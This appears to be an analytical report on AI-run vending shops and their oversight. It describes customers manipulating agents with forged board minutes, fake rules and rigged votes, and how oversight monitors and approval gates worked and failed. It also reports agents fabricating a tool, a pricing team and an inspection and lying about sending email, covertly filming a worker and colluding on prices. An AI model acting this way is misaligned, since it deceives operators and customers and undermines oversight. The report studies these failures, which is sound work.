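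The founders also object to human approval more broadly, because they expect agents to become a thousand or more times faster than people, which would make people an extreme bottleneck and give companies a strong reason to remove them. This may be true of work done entirely on computers, but it is less convincing for a snack shop, where a delivery can take days and an extra hour for approval makes little difference. Refunds are more urgent, but a half-hour wait for one is not unusual.

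Staff involvement also makes the agents' results look better than they would have been without help. Andon Labs wrote in 2025 that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" from its team. Its employees reminded agents of their profit goal and asked whether their plans were feasible, which helped to counter the stream of exploitative requests from customers. Anthropic's agents still needed a great deal of human support in phase two, including physical work and help getting out of awkward situations with customers. When Claudius mistook a vote on the CEO agent's name for an election and announced that an employee had become CEO, the project's overseers had to put the CEO agent back in charge.

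A shop's accounts leave out the losses that its staff prevented. If Andon Labs had bought ten MacBooks for $1,000 each and the agent had sold them for $5 each, the shop would have lost $9,950, or about 70% of the roughly $14,000 in total sales from all seven machines. Nobody placed the order, so the accounts show no loss from the agent's bad decision. A fairer assessment would list every request that a person refused and estimate what it would have cost.

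The MacBooks and the MIT email show that human approval can stop a bad action, but nobody outside Anthropic and Andon Labs can work out how often it did. Neither company's reports list the purchases and emails that people blocked, or give the number reviewed, the number refused or the time the reviews took. Anthropic does report that the CEO agent denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for leniency towards customers and authorised about eight times as many, but a model made those decisions.

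## Why did shop agents give goods away, and what reduced it?

Customers kept asking Claudius for favours, and it had trouble refusing, so it passed hundreds of requests for leniency on to its CEO agent. In the first phase of Project Vend, it lost money on discounts, free goods and metal cubes priced below cost. The second-phase shops did much better, probably largely because Claudius had to research an item before quoting a price. But research did little against customers who invented votes, company rules and board decisions, and Wall Street Journal reporters twice got the agent to make everything free.

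### The giveaways in phase one

Anthropic's employees persuaded Claudius on Slack to give them discounts. According to Anthropic, Claudius handed out numerous discount codes and then let many other customers use them to lower prices it had already quoted. It also gave some items away, including a bag of chips and a tungsten cube.

Claudius also offered Anthropic employees 25% off. One of them questioned the discount because "99% of your customers are Anthropic employees". Claudius called this an excellent point and later announced that it would simplify its prices and drop the discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

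Almost every customer qualified for Claudius's 25% employee discount, and a discount that size can easily use up a small shop's profit. If Claudius bought an item for $3 and priced it at $4, an employee would pay $3 and the shop would make nothing. The shop would lose money on anything with a smaller markup.

Claudius sometimes priced the metal cubes below cost, even before any discount, because it quoted prices without doing any research. Anthropic thinks the cubes could have been high-margin items, which seems right for a novelty that excited the whole office.

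Claudius also passed up easy profits. One customer offered $100 for a six-pack of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online in the US. Claudius could have made about $85 before delivery costs, but it only said it would keep the request in mind. It sold Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff fridge where the same drink was free, and continued after a customer pointed this out. It raised a price because of high demand only once, increasing Sumo Citrus from $2.50 to $2.95.

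### Was Claudius too helpful?

Anthropic suspects that Claude's training as a helpful assistant made it far too willing to agree to requests immediately. Its account of phase two compares the agents' decisions to those of "a friend who just wants to be nice". Petersson gives much the same explanation in the Latent Space interview. Andon Labs had wanted Claudius to act like an entrepreneur, who might stock an unusual item if five other people also asked for it, but it behaved like an assistant and got whatever anyone requested.

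Eagerness to please explains the discounts well, because the customer who wants one is in the chat and nobody there is defending the shop's profits. It doesn't explain why the agent failed to buy the Irn-Bru, since an assistant whose only fault was eagerness to please would have bought it. That failure looks more like poor business sense. The return of the discount codes may have been partly a memory problem, since Anthropic says that learning and memory were substantial challenges in phase one.

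Anthropic's employees tried to make Claudius misbehave as soon as they could chat with it. It refused orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on producing harmful substances, probably because Anthropic trains its models to refuse dangerous requests. A request for a discount looks harmless by comparison, and in most conversations it is.

These refusals were not completely reliable either. In the newsroom test, Claudius at first explained that cigarettes require a licence and don't belong in an office vending machine. The Wall Street Journal reported that it later offered to buy cigarettes, stun guns and pepper spray. Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that stress-tests its models, told the newspaper that the model in the experiment had fewer guardrails than the ones Anthropic offers its users. An ordinary Claude model may therefore be harder for customers to talk out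 of a refusal.

### Research before a quote

Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes in phase two. The first Claudius answered requests with low prices and optimistic delivery times. Anthropic then prompted Claudius to check both with its research tools before answering. Prices tended to go up and waits got longer, but the quotes were more realistic.

The procedure probably works because it gives the agent a second price to consider. If a customer asks for an item at $20, that is the only price in the conversation until the agent reads that the supplier charges $35. Its reply then has to account for both. The agent can still be helpful, since an accurate quote is useful to an honest customer, and it has a polite reason to refuse $20.

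Anthropic describes this as rediscovering that "bureaucracy matters", because checklists act as a kind of institutional memory. They suit an agent with an unreliable memory because it can follow them without remembering, for example, why it lost money on cubes the month before.

Anthropic gave Claudius the procedure as an instruction in a prompt, though it describes this as "forcing" Claudius to follow it. Claudius could still skip the research, or do it properly and then give the item away. Stricter software would block every quote until the agent had entered a supplier's price and a delivery date. Even that wouldn't help against a customer who claims that company policy requires a price of zero, because that claim doesn't depend on the supplier's price.

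The other new tools supported the research. Claudius could see what the shop had paid for its stock, use a browser to look up goods it had yet to buy, and track orders, suppliers and deliveries in a customer database. Another change helped with the workload, according to Backlund. A single agent had been switching between perhaps ten Slack conversations at once, so Andon Labs split it into branches, each with its own conversation and some shared memory. This should reduce mix-ups between orders, though a persuasive customer can still mislead an individual branch.

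Anthropic also credits better prompts with reducing unwise discounts. This is a little surprising, because Andon Labs had seen agents give discounts even when explicitly told not to. The new prompts may have been clearer, or the newer models may have been better at following them.

### The merchandise agent

Clothius, the agent that designed custom merchandise, made a decent profit on many of its products. Its most popular was a stress ball with Anthropic's branding. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports margins above 40% on the agent's personalised T-shirts and stress balls. The exception was a hat with the "Vendings and Stuff" name on it, which sold very cheaply for reasons Anthropic hasn't worked out.

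Anthropic thinks the new agent succeeded partly because it had a clearly separate job, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drinks. Custom goods may also have been easier to sell at a profit, because a stress ball that only one shop makes has no obvious market price for customers to look up, unlike a can of cola.

Clothius even made money on some types of tungsten cube. This became much easier after Andon Labs bought a laser etching machine and could engrave logos itself. Some of the improvement therefore came from the machine, and Anthropic doesn't say whether the shop's accounts include its cost.

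### Seymour Cash

Andon Labs' founders added a CEO agent, Seymour Cash, because Claudius wasn't prioritizing the shop's finances. Petersson says they prompted Seymour Cash very hard to put profit first. The CEO agent had a tool for setting targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius had to report back in a Slack channel the two agents shared.

In one message, the CEO agent, Seymour Cash, praised Claudius for revenue of $408.75, or 208% of the target, then reported a quarterly target of $15,000, current revenue of $2,649.20 and a remaining gap of $12,287.25. The correct gap is $12,350.80. The error is small, but ordinary software would have subtracted correctly. After one of the agents' all-night conversations, the CEO summed up their work as "$527+infinite pipeline across 4 continents".

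After Seymour Cash, the CEO, arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items halved. But Seymour Cash still approved Claudius's requests for leniency about eight times as often as it refused them.

Seymour Cash's refusals don't easily explain the 80% fall in discounts, because it approved 89% of requests. If it treated all kinds of request alike, it blocked only about 11% of the discounts Claudius proposed. Perhaps it refused most requests for discounts and approved nearly everything else. Or Claudius may have proposed far fewer discounts, either because it expected a refusal or because its own prompt had changed. Anthropic gives no breakdown that would settle this.

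The CEO also replaced discounts with refunds, which tripled, and store credits, which doubled. Anthropic points out that both gave up all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount gives up only part of it. Anthropic publishes the changes but not the number of cases, so the figures in the following table are invented. They assume every item costs the customer $10 and a discount is worth $2.

| Kind of leniency | Before the CEO | After the CEO |
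|---|---|---|
| Discounts | 100 × $2 = $200 | 20 × $2 = $40 |
| Free items | 10 × $10 = $100 | 5 × $10 = $50 |
| Refunds | 10 × $10 = $100 | 30 × $10 = $300 |
| Store credits | 10 × $10 = $100 | 20 × $10 = $200 |
| Total | $500 | $590 |

In this example, the shop gives away 18% more than before even though discounts have fallen by 80%. If it had started with more discounts and fewer refunds, the total would have fallen. To know whether its agent has become less generous, an operator needs to add up the money given away through every kind of concession.

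Some of the extra refunds may have been proper, since more customers paid in advance with payment links, and customers should get their money back if an order never arrives. In phase one, customers who hadn't yet paid had nothing to claim. Still, Anthropic itself concluded that the business may have started to make money in spite of the CEO rather than because of it.

### Why the supervisor had the same blind spots

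Seymour Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic thinks this is why they shared many deficiencies. A second check helps most when the checker makes different mistakes from the worker. Suppose a trick fools the shopkeeper one time in five and the supervisor one time in five. If their mistakes are independent, the trick gets past both of them one time in 25 (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04). If they make exactly the same mistakes, it gets past both one time in five, as often as it would with no supervisor.

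Two copies of a model with different prompts should fall somewhere between these extremes. Seymour Cash was strict at first, so its prompt had some effect. But Backlund recalls that when it insisted on the shop's margins, Claudius would describe a customer in a difficult situation who should get a discount. Seymour Cash would agree to an exception, and after more discussion the two would come to share the same view. Petersson hypothesizes that the models are still helpful assistants underneath, and that when they talk to each other for hours, their own messages crowd out outside information and they drift back to the behavior they were trained for.

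Another, simpler problem is that the CEO could learn about a customer from Claudius's sympathetic summary. A supervisor built on a different model would still be judging from that summary. It would have a better chance of disagreeing if it saw the customer's own messages, the cost of the item and the day's total concessions. Software could also enforce a daily limit on concessions that would hold even if both agents agreed to exceed it.

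By the time of the 2026 interview, Claudius and Seymour Cash were running on a newer Sonnet model and had divided the work, with Seymour Cash handling new projects, such as a mystery box, and Claudius handling everyday requests. Backlund says Claudius had become better at avoiding prices that were too low, so it no longer needed a strict boss as much.

### Newer models and tired testers

We can't tell how much each change contributed, because Anthropic changed the model twice and kept altering the setup, with no clean break between the two phases. The shops in New York and London also brought in new customers. Testing every combination of the other five changes (the purchase costs, the research, the prompts, Clothius and Seymour Cash) would take 32 runs (2⁵) for each model. That could be done in a simulation but not in a real office, because the same month can't be repeated under different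 conditions.

The customers also changed. Anthropic acknowledges that its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, largely because they had moved on to other tricks. Giveaways could therefore have fallen even if Claudius had stayed just as generous.

Petersson's later comments suggest that this mattered. In June 2026 he told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that six months after its installation the office machine was doing so well that it had become "a bit boring". The machine was installed in the spring of 2025, so this was roughly when the Wall Street Journal began its test, in which a fresh group of customers got both the old and the new version of the agent to give everything away. The new version was probably better than the old one, but some of the calm at Anthropic must have come from customers no longer trying so hard.

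### Votes, wages and onions

Anthropic's employees moved on to tricks that relied less on pleading. When Claudius held a vote to name the new CEO agent, an employee called Mihir suggested "Big Dawg". A colleague said their entire part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. After someone suggested changing "Big Dawg" to "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected CEO.

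Petersson remembers further vote-rigging, in which one person proposed the name Jimmy Apples and convinced Claudius that Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, had confirmed the support of every Apple employee. This added about 164,000 votes. Petersson says the human CEO resigned the next day, while Anthropic says the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic's account is probably more reliable, because Petersson was speaking from memory months later and named the wrong model for phase one in the same interview.

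In both accounts, Claudius counted votes that people only claimed to have. Software could have accepted one vote from each Slack account and kept the question fixed. The mistake could have cost money because Seymour Cash's rules required the CEO to approve every financial decision. If Claudius had applied that rule to Mihir, Mihir could have approved his own discounts.

In the shoplifting episode, Claudius claimed authority it didn't have. It first asked which items were missing so that it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee who had reported the thefts a security job at $10 an hour. The phase-one prompt had described Claudius as the owner of a vending machine, and owners can normally hire people. If the later prompt still did, the offer was less absurd than it looks. A list of actions that required permission, starting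 with hiring, would have been clearer.

The agents researched the price of the onion contract but missed that the contract was illegal. Seymour Cash looked up two suppliers, chose a middle price from the range it found, called the idea "Brilliant!" and suggested using the same contract for other bulk goods. But the Onion Futures Act bans such contracts at any price. The model had quite possibly come across the act in training, since it is popular legal trivia, but nothing in the conversation prompted it to think about the law. For anything other than an ordinary sale, the procedure also needed someone to check whether the shop was allowed to do it.

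Bystanders stopped both the onion contract and the security job. They could step in because the agent talked to customers in a company chat, where people with no stake in the deal could see what it was promising. If the agent had been talking privately with one customer, no bystander could have raised the minimum wage.

### The newsroom test

Anthropic turned to the Wall Street Journal because red teaming by its own staff had slowed. The newsroom's machine was a cabinet with a fridge and a touch screen. It had no locks or sensors, so the agent learned about a sale only when a customer tapped the screen. Joanna Stern unpacked the deliveries, filled the shelves and mounted a security camera on top of the machine.

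Both versions of Claudius researched products, set prices and haggled with staff on Slack.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Supervising agent | None | Seymour Cash |
| Time in use | About one week | About two weeks |
| Purchases without a person's approval | None | Orders of up to $80 each |
| What persuaded the agent | Long conversations and an invented company rule | A forged company document and board minutes |
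| Outcome | Prices at zero and more than $1,000 in the red | Everything free again |

The first version of Claudius was strict while only a handful of people could talk to it. Then Stern opened the channel to nearly 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigations reporter, tried to convince Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962 in the basement of Moscow State University. After more than 140 messages, Claudius announced an "Ultra-Capitalist Free-for-All", two hours when everything in the machine would be free.

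Rob Barry, the newspaper's director of data journalism, prolonged the giveaway. He told Claudius that it was breaking a company rule about revealing someone's identity in the chat, and demanded that it stop charging for goods. Claudius set every price to zero, even though the rule was obviously fake and had no clear connection to prices.

Claudius bought the PlayStation 5 for "marketing purposes" and gave it away along with the wine, the fish and nearly everything else in stock. Claudius also told one of Stern's colleagues that it had left cash for her beside the machine, and she went to look for it.

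The newspaper's headline put the loss at hundreds of dollars, although the agent was more than $1,000 in the red by the end of the first version. The return of the PlayStation probably accounts for the difference. The newspaper gives no final total and no separate figure for the second version. OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) also gives the figure of more than $1,000, but in an AI-generated summary that is not independent evidence.

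### A fraud that the agents recognised

In the second version, Seymour Cash ended the free promotion, and for a while Claudius rejected price cuts and special requests. Long then came back with a PDF that described the shop as a public-benefit corporation registered in Delaware, with a mission that included "fun, joy and excitement" for the newspaper's employees. She added minutes of an invented board meeting, which named people in the Slack channel as directors. According to the minutes, the board had suspended Seymour Cash's power to approve decisions and temporarily stopped all for-profit sales.

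Claudius warned its boss, Seymour Cash, that this looked like fraud. Seymour Cash replied that Long should get one of four named colleagues to confirm the meeting, and that Claudius should follow no orders from the board until one of them had. But the two agents kept discussing it, Seymour Cash eventually accepted the board's decision, and the shop gave everything away again.

The check that Seymour Cash proposed was also weaker than it sounded, because the four people were Long's colleagues and any of them could have vouched for the meeting as part of the game. "Rob" was presumably Rob Barry, who had made up the earlier rule. Andon Labs had installed the machine and could have said that no such board existed. An agent needs somebody outside the conversation whom it can ask about its owner's instructions, and a reliable way to recognise that person. Otherwise, people can mislead it with forged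 minutes, or with a copied Slack profile like the one that nearly got customers MacBooks for $5.

A minimum price in the checkout software would have been simpler still. Claudius's prices went straight to the touch screen, so the software could have refused any price below cost until Andon Labs confirmed it. Long and Barry would then have seen the normal price whatever they persuaded the agent to do. The $80 order limit in the second version didn't protect the stock because it applied to what the agent bought, not what it charged. The lack of a minimum price also let an agent sell a Cybertruck for $1 during Happy Hour.

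The second version was harder to fool in one respect, because it was suspicious of forged documents before it gave in, whereas the first accepted an invented rule from a chat message. But Long had also had a week to learn how the agent behaved. The second version faced better attacks, had a newer model and a supervisor, and could spend some money by itself, so we can't tell from the test which of these mattered most.

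Anthropic and Andon Labs told the newspaper that Claudius might have gone wrong because its context window filled up. As instructions, conversations and history accumulate, a model can more easily lose track of its goals and guardrails. This explanation fits the 140 messages about the Soviet Union, but it is less convincing for the board meeting, because the agents had understood the situation correctly and only had to stick to their decision. Petersson's idea that two assistants slowly persuade each other to change their minds seems to explain the meeting better. The operators could have tested the context-window explanation by restarting the agents with empty histories and showing them the same PDF.

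Graham thought the test had gone well. He praised the reporters as red teamers and said that everything they broke was something to fix. That view is fair for an experiment with cheap snacks, but less so for a real shop that loses its entire stock.

### The same trick in 2026

About 25 Fortune journalists tried to break Vendo, a newer Andon Labs agent, before a conference in Arizona in June 2026, where its task was to buy supplies for attendees. Fortune's *We Let AI Run a Vending Machine for our Trip to Arizona* (2026) describes Andon Labs' technology as powered by Claude. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo refused requests for edible insects, firearms and marijuana. It then rejected a letter that an editor had used Claude to write on the hotel's letterhead, which mentioned senior Fortune staff and told Vendo to treat the request as officially approved.

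This is encouraging, but the test was easier than the one in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom. Shop agents had been turning down sensitive items since phase one, and a forged letter is less likely to work when the model is already trained to refuse the request. Lichtenberg mentions no attempt to get ordinary goods for free, and nothing like Long's 140 messages. Vendo failed because dozens of simultaneous requests overwhelmed it, not because anyone deceived it. It recorded items as bought when they weren't, then ordered everything the night before the conference, and the goods arrived barely in time.

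Agents that no longer give goods away can treat other people unfairly instead. In an August 2026 simulation, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 ran competing vending machines and began to coordinate their prices, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon undercut it. Prompting an agent to give profit more weight, as Andon Labs did with Seymour Cash, might have been a reasonable fix for Claudius, but it could easily make these models' behavior worse.

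## What did monitoring catch, and what did it miss?

Bystanders could stop the onion contract because the agents had discussed it in a company chat. But customers never saw most of what an agent produced, such as its reasoning, notes and messages to other agents. Andon Labs had its staff and other language models read this material. Its published findings include an invented tool, pricing team and safety inspection. All three fabrications came out when one of the founders questioned the agent, and Andon Labs doesn't credit an automated monitor with finding any of them.

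### How Andon Labs watched its agents

In August 2025, staff at Andon Labs read the customer conversations by hand. They couldn't also read all the agents' tool calls, reasoning and messages to each other, so they used language models for part of the review.

Some of these models, which the company calls oversight agents, ran alongside the shop agents and reported problems in real time. Andon Labs told them to look for obviously harmful content and clear cases of misalignment, meaning an agent pursuing aims its operator didn't intend. To save money, it showed them a short window of messages rather than everything the shop agent had read.

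Andon Labs also occasionally exported an agent's history in chunks long enough to fill the context window of a reasoning model (one that works through a problem in text before answering), and had the model search them for misbehaviour. This could reveal a problem that had developed over weeks, but only afterwards. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the research organisation GovAI, calls this kind of review "offline" because it examines actions an agent has already taken.

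The messages agents sent each other were the ones staff had least time to read, and also the strangest. Andon Labs found that its agents were consistently wordier and less professional with each other than with customers. After a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, an operations agent told the CEO agent that the idea could bring in more than $500 a month with "zero risk". The CEO agent replied that this meant "EMPIRE TRANSFORMATION!"

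### Why the windows overlapped

Suppose a monitor reads an eight-message conversation in two parts, messages 1–4 and then 5–8. In message 4, a customer writes, "My manager says I can have the laptop for free." In message 5, the agent replies, "Great, I've added it to your order." The monitor first sees a request with no answer, then an agent adding something to an order, and neither is very alarming.

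If the windows overlap by two messages, the monitor reads 1–4, 3–6 and 5–8, and the second window contains both the request and the reply. In general, an overlap of *k* messages keeps any *k* + 1 neighbouring messages together in at least one window. An overlap of two keeps any three-message exchange together but can still split an exchange of four. It also makes the monitor read most of a long conversation twice. Andon Labs doesn't give the size of its windows.

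Overlap doesn't help a monitor catch a false claim about something much earlier. Suppose the agent writes in message 300, "I ordered your headphones on Tuesday." A monitor reading messages 297–300 can't see Tuesday's tool calls, so it can't tell whether the agent placed the order. Andon Labs calls this lack of context the obvious limitation of its oversight agents and introduced the later analysis partly to make up for it.

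A model with the full history could look for the order, but it would need outside information to judge many claims. Anthropic reports that its employees tried to buy gold bars from Claudius below the market price. This would look like an ordinary sale to a monitor that had no data on gold prices.

An operator could fix part of this by adding a few facts to every window, such as the agent's list of tools, its open orders and its balance. A monitor could then check the claim about the headphones against the order list without reading 300 messages.

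### Private notes and reasoning

Andon Labs also tried to find out what its agents' goals were. Every day, it sent each agent a scheduled message asking it to reflect on its goals and actions. The agents could also write notes that Andon Labs told them nobody else could see, but its staff and oversight systems monitored these notes.

The promise of privacy was meant to help expose an agent's real goals. If an agent told customers that an item was out of stock but wrote in a private note that it was holding the item back for a better price, its operator would have good evidence of deliberate deception. Andon Labs publishes no private note that shows this kind of contradiction.

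The trick also works only while the agent believes the promise. In phase one of Project Vend, Claudius worked out that its "email" was really Slack. Andon Labs has described the notes publicly, so a later model may have been trained on that description.

Andon Labs always told reasoning models to write a summary of their reasoning, because some would otherwise reason internally and output only tool calls. The company still considers these summaries worth reading, though it accepts that a more capable model could realise that its operator reads them but not the internal reasoning, and use this to hide its motives.

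### The invented shopping cart

The office agents sometimes gave customers false information, for example about special orders. Andon Labs thinks most of this was unintentional and happened because the correct information no longer fitted in the agent's context window or the agent failed to check with a tool. The agent usually apologised when someone pointed out the mistake. A few cases looked more deliberate.

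An agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 told Backlund that it used a script to log in to Andon Labs' Amazon account, fill the cart and stop at the last button, which a person had to click. The script didn't exist. When Backlund asked for details, the agent described the browser and the stored login cookies. He said he didn't think it had such a tool and asked whether it was lying. It answered that the script ran on a backend server and so didn't appear in the list of tools he could see.

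Backlund then asked for the tool's name and inputs. The agent gave both and listed what the tool supposedly returned, including an ID for a checkout link that would expire after 15 minutes. Backlund finally warned the agent that if it lied, it could be given a new underlying model, monitored intensely or shut down. The agent agreed to stop filling carts in advance but never admitted that it had made up the tool.

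This fabrication is worrying because it concerned the approval gate. A reviewer who believed the agent might have assumed that software had already checked the product, quantity and address. Backlund could recognise the fabrication because his company ran the agent's software, but a customer probably couldn't have. An oversight model with the agent's list of tools could have flagged the first answer.

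### The pricing team and the safety inspection

Two other fabrications came from gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. Petersson asked the agent who on its team made sure prices were fair to everyone. It invented a "Pricing and Finance Team" with four roles and said at least two of them reviewed every price change.

Petersson asked for the names of the people on the team. The agent noted in its reasoning that it had no actual names and should "not fabricate real names". It decided to use generic names instead, then presented Alex Martinez, Priya Patel, Maria Chen and Luis Gomez as the team members.

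Petersson also asked for the latest monthly safety inspection document, which didn't exist, and later asked whether the agent had found it. In the reasoning that followed, which Andon Labs published, the agent recognised that it had neither the file nor a tool to fetch it. It considered replying that it was still retrieving the document. It also considered whether it could make up data, and decided that its policy didn't prohibit "generating data". It then planned to provide a link with a plausible ID, which it judged "fine" even though it noted that it had to be honest and couldn't guarantee that the link was real.

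The agent gave Petersson the link and a summary of an inspection on 31 July 2025 that had supposedly found no fire hazards. It also told him it had emailed him the PDF. In its reasoning, the agent had noted that it couldn't send email and then written, "But we can say we did."

This is unusually clear evidence that an agent knew it was making a false statement. But the final summary also invents a repair to worn cabinet hinges, which appears nowhere in the published reasoning. Simple checks would have exposed the rest of what the agent invented. The ID in the link was the digits in order, alternating with the letters *a* to *j*, and nobody could have opened the file.

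### Why the agents lied, and who noticed

Andon Labs thinks practically all the deception it found came from agents making things up to please customers. This fits gpt-oss-20b well, since it wrote in its reasoning that the user was persistent and that it should comply as best it could. It fits GPT-5 less well, because an agent that wanted to please Backlund could have admitted the mistake when he accused it of lying. GPT-5 may have been trying to stay consistent with its earlier answers, and the threat of a shutdown gave it another reason not to confess. Andon Labs doesn't publish GPT-5's reasoning for that conversation, so we can't tell.

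The founders' questions probably encouraged the fabrications too. Asking who is on the team implies that there is a team, and "Did you find the document yet?" implies that there is a document. The questioning was partly red teaming, and it found a real weakness, but agents could lie much less often in ordinary conversations.

Andon Labs gives eight examples of failures but doesn't credit an automated monitor with discovering any of them. The oversight models may have found some, such as the "nuclear" payment crisis, since staff couldn't read all the agents' reasoning. The company doesn't say how many alerts the models raised, how many were false, or how many incidents they missed.

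An operator could measure what share of lies a monitor catches by planting false order confirmations in old conversations. If the monitor reported 15 out of 20, it would have caught 75% of them. The operator would also need to count false alarms. If a monitor reads 10,000 harmless windows a day and wrongly flags 1%, staff have 100 false alerts to read every day.

### An agent that thought it was human

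People noticed the oddest failure in Project Vend almost immediately but couldn't explain it. It began on 31 March 2025 with Sarah, the Andon Labs contact Claudius had invented. According to Anthropic, Claudius claimed during the argument about her that night that it had gone in person to 742 Evergreen Terrace, the cartoon family's address in *The Simpsons*, to sign its first contract with Andon Labs. Claudius then began to act as if it were a real person.

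The next morning, it told customers that it would deliver their products itself, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. Employees pointed out that a language model can't wear clothes or carry anything. This prompted its attempts to email Anthropic's security team.

Eventually Claudius worked out that it was April Fool's Day. In its notes, it described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened, and claimed to have learned there that someone had modified it, as a joke, to believe it was human. Claudius gave this explanation to the puzzled employees and went back to running the shop.

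In this case, the agent's notes could have misled a monitor who read them. They contained a plausible explanation, and nobody could have known it was false without asking the security team. The daily reflection that Andon Labs later described has the same weakness, because an agent's mistaken explanation will appear there too.

Anthropic doesn't know how Claudius recovered, and it doesn't mention staff pausing or resetting the agent. Claudius's own false story seems to have ended the episode. Because the cause was unknown, Anthropic couldn't be sure that later changes had fixed the problem. It also warns that if many businesses used agents built on similar models, the agents could go wrong for similar reasons and the effects could cascade.

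### Power-seeking

Andon Labs also checked whether agents were trying to gain power. It found that they sought new markets and more customers, as a growing business would, but nothing more. It saw no agent try to collect sensitive information from customers, or refuse maintenance or a shutdown. In one deployment, two operations agents worked under a CEO agent for months, and neither tried to overrule or sidestep it.

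If anything, the agents gave power away too easily. One created its own board of directors and appointed a trusted customer as chairman.

The monitors had a good chance of noticing cruder power-seeking, such as asking for a customer's password or refusing to shut down, because it would appear in the agent's messages and be recognisable with little context. Slower power-seeking would be harder to detect. An agent that wins customers to increase the shop's profit looks much the same as one that wins them to increase its own influence, and an agent with a hidden plan might leave it out of its reasoning summary.

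The office agents also had few opportunities to gain power, because a person made the final purchases and reviewed emails to outsiders. The finding is reassuring about the models of 2025 in those shops, but it is weak evidence of how an agent would behave with its own bank account and unrestricted email.

### The delay before a correction

How much harm monitoring can prevent depends on the total time it takes to discover a problem and correct it. If an agent starts sending 30 unwanted emails an hour at 8 p.m. and staff notice at 8 a.m., it will have sent 360 by then. If they take ten minutes to switch it off, it will send another five, so almost all the harm comes from the delay in noticing.

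An approval gate holds an action until someone reviews it, so Andon Labs' reviewer could stop the email to MIT before the software sent it. The company says its oversight agents report problems but don't block them. The AI Village published its agents' transcripts, but nobody stopped their unwanted emails in time. Bottleneck Labs halted its worst agent only after recipients complained.

Some delays in noticing problems in Project Vend were long but fairly harmless. Staff found that Claudius and Seymour Cash had chatted all night, for 12 hours and 47 minutes according to Seymour Cash's own summary. Anthropic eventually dealt with the habit through more aggressive prompting. An agent with a payment tool could have done much more damage in the same time.

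Andon Labs' office agent, Bengt, hired a worker to assemble a gym and watched him through a camera, without telling him about the camera or that his employer was an AI. The company's post *towards a happy future with ai employers* treats this as a mistake and promises disclosure to future workers. When staff phoned the worker afterwards, he said he had guessed from the voice on the phone that his employer was an AI, and he had no complaints. Petersson has said that staff watched Bengt closely, but apparently nobody told the worker during the job.

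Omissions can take longer to discover because they leave nothing suspicious in the log. Luna, the agent that manages Andon Market, wrote an attendance policy and then forgot it. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and that Luna needed a reminder of its own rules before it dismissed the worker. A monitor that searches for harmful messages would find none here, so it would have to compare the shift records with the policy to catch the lapse.

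Andon Labs' rule for stepping in wouldn't have covered the delay in dismissing the employee either. The company said people intervene only when the AI makes an illegal or unethical decision, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. It also said a human manager would probably have dismissed the employee sooner.

| Problem | When people noticed | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
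| Onion contract | Before the agents completed the deal | Seymour Cash cancelled it |
| Happy Hour | Before anyone bought the promised goods | The agent cancelled the orders |
| Claudius's belief that it was human | During the episode | Claudius invented an explanation |
| All-night conversation | The next morning | Anthropic later changed the prompts |
| Bengt's failure to disclose the camera | Andon Labs' account doesn't say | The company promised disclosure next time |
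| Luna's forgotten attendance policy | After repeated lateness | Luna dismissed the employee after a reminder |

### Monitoring since August 2025

Andon Labs doesn't appear to have published a second safety report, and its later statements describe its monitoring only in general terms. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they are "monitoring every interaction, analyzing the traces" at Andon Market, but they don't explain how much of this people do and how much models do. NBC News reports that the team still approves significant purchases but otherwise tries to intervene as little as possible.

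Luna seems to have continued making false statements under this monitoring. OECD's *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, lists lies Luna told about its actions in the store.

In September 2026, Andon Labs opened a waiting list for outsiders to use Pion, the platform it runs its own businesses on. Pion's agents can have email, a phone and banking, and the company wants outsiders to run many more experiments than it could run itself, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026). It isn't clear who will monitor these businesses. Backlund caught the invented cart tool because he knew which tools his agent had and kept asking about them. He can't do that for every business on Pion, so finding similar lies will depend much more on the customers who run the businesses and on automated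 monitors. Andon Labs has never published those monitors' success rate.

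## How were fundraising agents kept from contacting strangers?

The strangers whom the AI Village's agents emailed had not chosen to deal with them, unlike the people who bought snacks from an office agent and could complain in the same chat. AI Digest, which runs the Village, had no general rule against these messages for almost nine months. During that time, strangers were safe mainly because the agents were bad at finding their addresses. In December 2025 AI Digest told the agents to stop sending these messages, and in April 2026 it gave them a tool for requesting approval. The agents mostly seem to have obeyed, although the rule at first left out several ways of reaching people.

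### What the agents had to work with

Each agent can reach strangers in many ways besides email. It can install any program on its Linux computer, and AI Digest gives it a Google Workspace account, which includes Gmail. As Binksmith explains, many websites also let users sign in with Google. Some agents have used their accounts to join Substack, Twitter and Printful, a service that prints merchandise. Each agent also has an account on GitHub, where programmers share code and comment on each other's work.

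Anyone can watch the agents live and read their group chat, memories and reasoning. Until the summer of 2025, viewers could also write in the chat. They helped agents that were stuck, sent them on random quests and sometimes trolled them. AI Digest began moderating the chat earlier than planned.

The staff rarely step in. In a typical 20-hour week, they send one message to start the goal and perhaps one to four more. Until AI Digest introduced the approval tool in April 2026, no rule required anyone to read an agent's email before it went out.

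### The 2025 fundraiser

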